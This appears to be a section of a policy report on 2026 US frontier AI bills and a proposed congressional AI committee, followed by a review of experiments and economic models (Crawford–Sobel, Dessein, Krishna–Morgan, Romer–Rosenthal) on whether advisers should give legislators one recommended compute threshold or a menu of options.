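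Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. A few days later, Cruz said it was still unclear whether the two parties could agree. Because no text had been published, outside experts could not check the bill for gaps the way they had checked the June draft of the FRONTIER Act.

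Kennedy, the only Republican at the briefing, separately asked the Senate to pass another kill switch bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul's objection was enough to block it, SBS News reports. Lieu still hoped for a vote on the House version after the election.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Unless the bills pass before the session ends in early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The sponsors could use the delay to fix known faults, such as the FRONTIER Act's lack of a way to lower its threshold.

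### A select committee

Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI in September, and Lieu privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that House Democrats were preparing a committee with subpoena power. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has argued for a joint committee with members from both chambers.

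Responsibility for AI is now spread across committees. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and the Kill Switch Act amends the law on homeland security. A select committee could hire a few specialists and keep them working on AI, and a joint committee could give both chambers the same evidence. The senior House Democrat who doubted Coxon's warning liked the idea because it would be "a waste" for every committee's staff to learn about AI in depth.

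If other committees stop learning about AI, they will depend on the select committee's choice of experts. A chair who already favours a pause or opposes all regulation could then narrow the advice for everyone. The old Office of Technology Assessment reduced this problem by giving both parties equal votes on its board. A select committee could let each party choose some of the witnesses and staff.

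Subpoena power may be the best reason to create a committee. Its members could demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report and hear experts with opposing views explain it in closed session. A committee majority could normally issue a subpoena without the other party's votes, whereas the board of a revived technology office would need them.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided in September whether to support the idea. Some members feared losing authority over AI to the proposed select committee, and incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it. They are reasonably concerned about creating another body that holds hearings but cannot advance legislation, as House select committees have often been. A fixed date for sending its recommendations to committees that can advance legislation would help, particularly if the select committee also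 had to publish the options it rejected.

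## One recommendation or several: experiments and models of advice

The senators who met Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark in September 2026 heard warnings and demands. No one knows how they would have responded to a comparison of the pending bills instead. An experiment could test this kind of question by giving different politicians different forms of advice. Researchers have run several experiments on how politicians use evidence, but the closest to this comparison was a survey about closing hospitals, published in 1995. Economists have worked out in theory when a decision-maker should follow the number an adviser recommends and when it is safer to choose from several options.

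### What people send to American agencies

When a federal agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite comments from the public and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to find out who supplies regulators with evidence about AI. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies, choosing only rules and requests that had led to some response, such as a report or guidance. They dropped comments shorter than two pages and duplicates from letter-writing campaigns, which left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

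Businesses cited fewer sources in these comments than any other kind of organisation, although critics of the AI industry often warn that companies could overwhelm regulators with technical material. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one cited by a business, in comments of equal length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Laws and court cases |
|---|---|---|---|
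| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | no clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | no clear difference |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | no clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

More than half of the 779 commenters whose citations the researchers could trace this way cited their own organisation's work at least once. But only 38 of them (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) produced 55% of these self-citations. About 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, and the share did not differ reliably between groups. When businesses cited their own research, though, 64% of it was preprints.

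Using Pielke's terms, Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source, compare universities to science arbiters, and call businesses issue advocates. The data can't support those labels because, as the researchers acknowledge, they did not record which policies a comment favoured. A group that wants a pause can cite 50 papers, all in favour of a pause, and a company can describe three possible thresholds fairly without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also describe civil society groups as acting like advocates, drawing on whatever sources support their position.

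The study measures how well commenters document their claims, but not whether they widen or narrow the range of options. Measuring that would require recording which thresholds each comment discusses and whether it gives the drawbacks of the one it prefers. How much the comments matter is also unclear. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text.

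### Two parties, two sets of research

Legislators don't all see the same evidence either. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Only 5% to 6% of the scientific papers cited appeared in documents from both sides. Many papers were cited only once and so could not have appeared on both, but even allowing for that, the expected share was 12% to 13% if party made no difference. Among papers that committees cited at least twice, both parties' committees had used 31%, against an expected 59%. For think tanks the figures were 21% and 51%.

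The parties' interest in different subjects only partly explains this, because the researchers found little overlap even when they matched documents with nearly identical titles. In one pair, on the minimum wage, a left-leaning think tank cited research on how a higher wage affects different groups of people, while a right-leaning one cited almost only research on job losses. The two documents cited 62 papers in total, and only one of those papers appeared in both.

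Both documents could be accurate, but a legislator who read only one would have seen only some of the consequences. The same could easily happen with an AI threshold if one adviser collects papers on misuse and another on the costs to small developers. A list of options doesn't solve this if a single like-minded source writes it. The data end in 2021, before most frontier AI legislation. The committee documents also include witness statements, so they partly reflect whom the chair invited.

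### Whether research changes what politicians do

*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in the US Congress with 96 offices and 226 researchers. Trained staff asked one group of offices what they needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who worked on it. The other offices received publicly available research materials.

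About six months later, the offices that had met researchers rated the value of research for understanding an issue 7% higher than the others, and 23% more of them had introduced a child or family bill that mentioned research evidence. But Crowley and colleagues found no difference in how much the two groups valued research for making a specific decision or for defending a position they already held. Legislators can also cite research in a bill just for show. The trial shows that regular contact with researchers affects how offices think and write, but it did not compare different forms of advice.

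*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) provides firmer evidence of a change in policy, from two experiments with local governments in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The researchers then offered to sell them the results of a real study of such a programme. On average, officials were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results. Most adjusted their estimates afterwards, and by more if the study was large, but about a quarter did not.

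The second experiment covered 1,818 mayors at a national convention. The researchers invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% attended. After 15 to 24 months, 32% of the towns in the uninvited group were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised the probability by 10 percentage points. The average effect across everyone invited, including those who did not attend, was about 0.38 × 10, or roughly 4 points.

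One well-supported option can therefore change policy. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, nearly a third of the towns were using them anyway, and several good trials had shown that they worked. No frontier AI threshold is close to being as cheap, simple, widely used and well tested. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a plain recommendation without evidence might have had a similar effect, which they did not test. They also did not give any mayors a comparison of reminder letters with other ways to collect taxes.

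### How politicians choose

If advisers present several options, the wording can change which one legislators choose. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision tasks as ordinary citizens. In one task, 377 members chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers randomly varied which plan they described as current policy.

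According to *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 34% of members chose the 3% plan over the 5% plan when the 5% plan was labeled current policy. When only the label was switched to the 3% plan, 69% chose it. Among citizens, the same switch raised support for the 3% plan from 40% to 68%.

In another task, a government loan programme had earned back less than promised and its managers wanted another $100 million. Of the members, 84% voted to continue it, compared with 71% of citizens. Some members had to imagine reporters asking about their vote a month before an election, but this made no clear difference. In a third task, members chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the researchers described the outcomes as gains, 41% took the gamble, compared with 80% when they described the same outcomes as losses.

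An adviser who lists "keep the line at 10^26" first and calls it current policy may thus give it a large advantage. Describing a pause in terms of the treatments it delays rather than the accidents it avoids could matter as much. Advisers can reduce these effects by describing each option both ways, and by stating the future effects of the current rule as carefully as those of the alternatives. However, the experiments used short hypothetical tasks, while members considering a real bill have months to hear the other description from somebody else.

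In the survey that comes closest to comparing one option with several, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed short scenarios to doctors and provincial legislators in Ontario (*Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*). According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, half of the legislators were asked whether to close a particular hospital, while the other half could close either of two. Those with two candidates were more likely to close none. Similarly, when one new drug was available for a patient with hip pain, 72% of family doctors prescribed it, but when there were two similar drugs, only 53% prescribed either.

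This is probably because two similar options are hard to choose between, and doing nothing avoids the difficulty. Redelmeier suggested that this helped defeat health care reform in 1994, when members of Congress faced several competing plans. Congress also had several competing AI bills in the autumn of 2026 and passed none, although there were many other reasons for that.

Later studies of doctors cast doubt on the finding. In *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski gave the hip scenario to 190 physicians and found that a second drug made no difference. A trial published in 2025 found the opposite effect. Collins (2025), one of the trial's researchers, reports in the post *More options, more action* that 44% of physicians changed a patient's treatment when they saw one suitable alternative and 62% did so when they saw two or more. The results may differ because the extra alternatives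 in the newer trial made physicians more likely to find one that suited the patient, whereas the two drugs in the hip scenario were much alike.

None of these studies directly compares a single recommendation with a set of options and their consequences. The Ontario survey varied the number of options, but no adviser recommended any of them, and the researchers recorded whether legislators acted, not whether they chose well. A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give some legislative aides a brief recommending a threshold of 10^26 operations, and others a brief of the same length comparing three thresholds. They could then ask the aides which dangerous models each threshold would miss, and check whether the aides' choices matched the priorities they had stated beforehand.

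### An adviser who wants a slightly higher line

Formal models can compare kinds of advice that nobody has tested, provided their assumptions are roughly right. The standard one comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Its main theorem says that a biased adviser can credibly report only a range, not an exact value. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem.)

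Suppose a legislature has to set a threshold between 0 and 1. The best value is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the adviser knows it. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance between the threshold it sets and the best one, so a large error is much worse than a small one. The adviser always wants a threshold 0.1 higher than the best one, and the legislature knows this.

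For example, 0 could stand for 10^24 training operations and 1 for 10^27, the range in recent proposals for international agreements. If each equal step on the scale multiplies compute by the same factor, an increase of 0.1 roughly doubles it. The adviser might work for a developer and want the threshold set at twice the number of operations that would be best for the legislature.

The adviser cannot credibly report an exact number. If the legislature believed exact reports, an adviser who knew that 0.5 was best would say 0.6. If the legislature subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the adviser would add 0.2. A vague statement is more credible because the adviser could exaggerate only by a large amount, which might overshoot what the adviser wants.

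Say the adviser reports only whether the best threshold is below or above some cut-off *c*. After hearing "below", the legislature does best to choose the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. After hearing "above", it chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. For the adviser to be honest on both sides of the cut-off, the two choices have to be equally attractive when the best threshold is exactly *c*. The adviser's favourite, *c* + 0.1, must then lie halfway between them:

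*c* + 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], so *c* = 0.3.

The adviser can therefore credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the legislature responds with 0.15 or 0.65. For example, if the best threshold is 0.25, the adviser wants 0.35. That is 0.2 away from 0.15 and 0.3 away from 0.65, so the adviser honestly says "below". Three credible statements are impossible here because, by the same reasoning, each range has to be 0.4 longer than the one below it, and three ranges would need a scale longer than 1.2.

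Without advice, the legislature would choose 0.5 and expect a loss of 1/12, or 0.083. With the two statements, the expected loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or 0.031. But the economist Wouter Dessein pointed out in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a decision-maker can often do better by handing over the decision. If the legislature commits to adopting whatever number the adviser names, the threshold is always 0.1 too high, and the loss is 0.1² = 0.010. The adviser also prefers this arrangement. The legislature's typical error in compute is a factor of about 7 without advice, about 3.4 with the two statements, and 2 if it adopts the adviser's number.

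The result depends on how far apart the two sides are:

| How much higher the adviser wants the threshold | Loss without advice | Loss with the most informative credible statements | Loss from adopting the adviser's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 (three statements) | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 (two statements) | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 (two statements) | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 (nothing is credible) | 0.090 |

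Adopting the number is better than having no advice as long as the difference is below about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. This is a serious argument for a single recommendation, because a legislature that shares most of an adviser's aims gains more by adopting the adviser's number than by asking for a general impression and choosing its own.

The legislature can do slightly better still by setting a limit. If the adviser wants a threshold 0.1 too high and the law allows any value up to 0.9, the expected loss falls to just under 0.009, because the ceiling prevents some of the excess at the top. The limit has to be on the side where the adviser is likely to err. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its 10^26 threshold but not lower it, which protects against an official who is too strict but not one who is too lenient.

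### Advisers who disagree

A legislature can also ask a second adviser. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied this in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), in which two advisers both know the best answer and speak one after the other. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but if they are biased in the same direction, the legislature learns no more than it would from the less biased one alone.

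Suppose the best threshold is 0.6, an industry adviser wants 0.7 and a safety campaigner wants 0.5. The industry adviser recommends a threshold first, and the legislature accepts it unless the campaigner proposes one so low that the campaigner would not want it if the industry adviser had been honest.

If the industry adviser honestly says 0.6, the campaigner's objection counts only if the campaigner proposes a number below 0.4. The campaigner prefers 0.6 to that, so the campaigner stays quiet and the legislature gets the right answer. If the industry adviser says 0.7 instead, the campaigner can object with any number below 0.5, and so can get a threshold just under 0.5, very near the campaigner's favourite. That threshold is further from the industry adviser's favourite than 0.6 is, so the industry adviser does better by telling the truth.

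This check on exaggeration fails near the bottom of the scale, where the campaigner has no number low enough to be convincing. Krishna and Morgan showed that the advisers may reveal everything if they can also answer each other's objections, so a hearing with rebuttals is better than a series of separate briefings. A committee that invites only developers should expect to learn little from the extra witnesses. But the second adviser is useful only because both know the facts. On frontier AI, the people who disagree with developers usually lack the developers' data, so a legislature may hear opposing views without the check on exaggeration that makes them valuable.

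### A single proposal against a menu

In the cases discussed so far, the legislature lacks knowledge but either keeps control of the decision or gives it away willingly. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal examined the opposite case in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), where voters know what they want but can only accept or reject one proposal. If they reject it, the existing policy continues.

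The scale now measures how strict a law is, from 0 for no law to 1 for the strictest law under discussion. A legislator wants 0.5, and there is no law yet. The legislator will accept any proposal closer to 0.5 than 0 is, which means anything up to 1. Someone who wants 0.9 can therefore propose it and get it, though the legislator would prefer a much weaker law. If the existing law were at 0.3, the legislator would accept nothing above 0.7. The person who writes the proposal has the most power when the legislator is least satisfied with the existing rules, and an alarming incident can quickly make those rules look worse.

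Legislatures can usually amend bills, which weakens this power. But they often lack the time or knowledge to write an alternative, and some procedures don't allow one. For instance, when the European Commission changes the AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, Parliament and the Council can object to the new number but cannot substitute their own.

A menu limits the adviser's power. If the adviser also has to offer laws of 0.3 and 0.6, the legislator picks 0.6, and the legislator's loss falls from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.1² = 0.01. If the menu included every value, the legislator would pick 0.5 and the adviser would have no power.

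An adviser who chooses the options can regain some of that power. Suppose the legislator wants 0.5 and the adviser wants 0.9. If the adviser offers 0.05, 0.9 and 1, the options seem to range from very mild to very strict, but they leave a gap around 0.5, and the legislator picks 0.9 because it is the closest. The missile defence options of 1985 all continued the research, which left a gap of this kind, whether or not anyone intended it.

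Advisers could cover the whole range with neighbouring options no more than 0.2 apart, so that every legislator finds one within 0.1 of what they want. But the Ontario survey suggests that closely spaced options may be harder to choose between, which could leave the existing policy in place. Five or six clearly different options are probably a reasonable compromise, although no experiment has tested that number on legislators.

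The method used to search for policies can also determine which options are on the menu. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find promising combinations of policies against harms such as political manipulation by AI. For that harm, they had 31 possible measures, which can be combined in 2^31 (just over 2 billion) ways. The search scored each combination on the harm it seemed to prevent, its cost and its popularity with ordinary people.

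The search selected only a few measures, all cheap and popular, when the weights were equal, and many more when preventing harm had more weight. Barnett and colleagues offer the results as a starting point for discussion and let policymakers change the weights, which is the right safeguard. If legislators saw only the final list, they might not realise that a choice of weights had already removed most of the alternatives. An AI model estimated how much harm each combination would prevent, so the scores reflect perceived rather than measured effects.

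A menu does not solve the problem in Crawford and Sobel's model. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the legislator knows what every option would do, but a legislator reading about AI thresholds has to take the adviser's word for it. An adviser who wants a high threshold can include a low one on the list and exaggerate its costs. A menu therefore mainly protects legislators from advisers with different values, and does much less for legislators who cannot check the facts.

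### Where the models fit AI badly

The assumption that fits worst is that the adviser knows the right answer. Nobody knows the best compute threshold for frontier AI, even given an agreed view of how much risk to accept. If the adviser's own estimate has a typical error of *e*, the loss from adopting the adviser's number rises to

0.010 + *e*².

This is lower than the 0.083 from an uninformed guess only while *e* is below about 0.27, which is a factor of 6.5 on the compute scale used here. Experts may well be wrong by that much, since existing proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, though some of that spread comes from different values. Information can also be expensive to get. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) changes the standard model so that the adviser has to acquire the information before giving advice. That is closer to the position of outside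 experts on AI, although they cannot buy some of the information they need.

The legislature must also know which way the adviser leans. An academic with no shares in any company might seem unbiased but hold strong views about catastrophe or open-source software. The chief executive of a leading developer might want loose rules to save money, strict rules to hold back competitors, or strict rules out of real fear. A legislature that misjudges the adviser's leaning could set an upper limit where it needed a lower one.

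Real legislators also have differing goals, and a witness at an open hearing addresses all of them at once. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the standard model to several listeners. The choice also has more than one dimension, since a member could want a low threshold with light duties or a high one with heavy duties, and neither is simply stricter than the other.

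In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can lie freely because nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a second family of models, in which the adviser can withhold information but cannot lie about it. In these models, if a developer wants a high threshold but doesn't show that it is safe, legislators assume the developer has no proof and set the threshold low. Developers with moderately good evidence therefore have a reason to publish it. The same reasoning then applies to developers with weaker evidence, until nearly all disclose.

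Independent tests and audits would move AI policy closer to this second situation. But a developer's silence is informative only if legislators know that the evidence exists and can see no innocent reason for withholding it. Developers can often cite trade secrets or security as a reason. A law that requires certain tests and makes developers report when they have withheld a result would make silence easier to interpret.

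The models also assume that the best answer stays the same after the decision, which it does not with AI. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a legislature that wants to keep covering models with the same abilities has to divide its compute threshold by six every year. On a scale where 1 represents a thousandfold difference, that is a move of

log 6 ÷ log 1000 ≈ 0.26.

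An adviser's number that was 0.1 too high when the legislature adopted it would be 0.36 too high a year later, and the loss would have grown from 0.010 to about 0.13. A legislature with no adviser that made a new guess allowing for the trend would expect to lose 0.083. A legislature therefore gets the small loss in Dessein's result only if it lets its adviser keep revising the number, rather than fixing it in statute.
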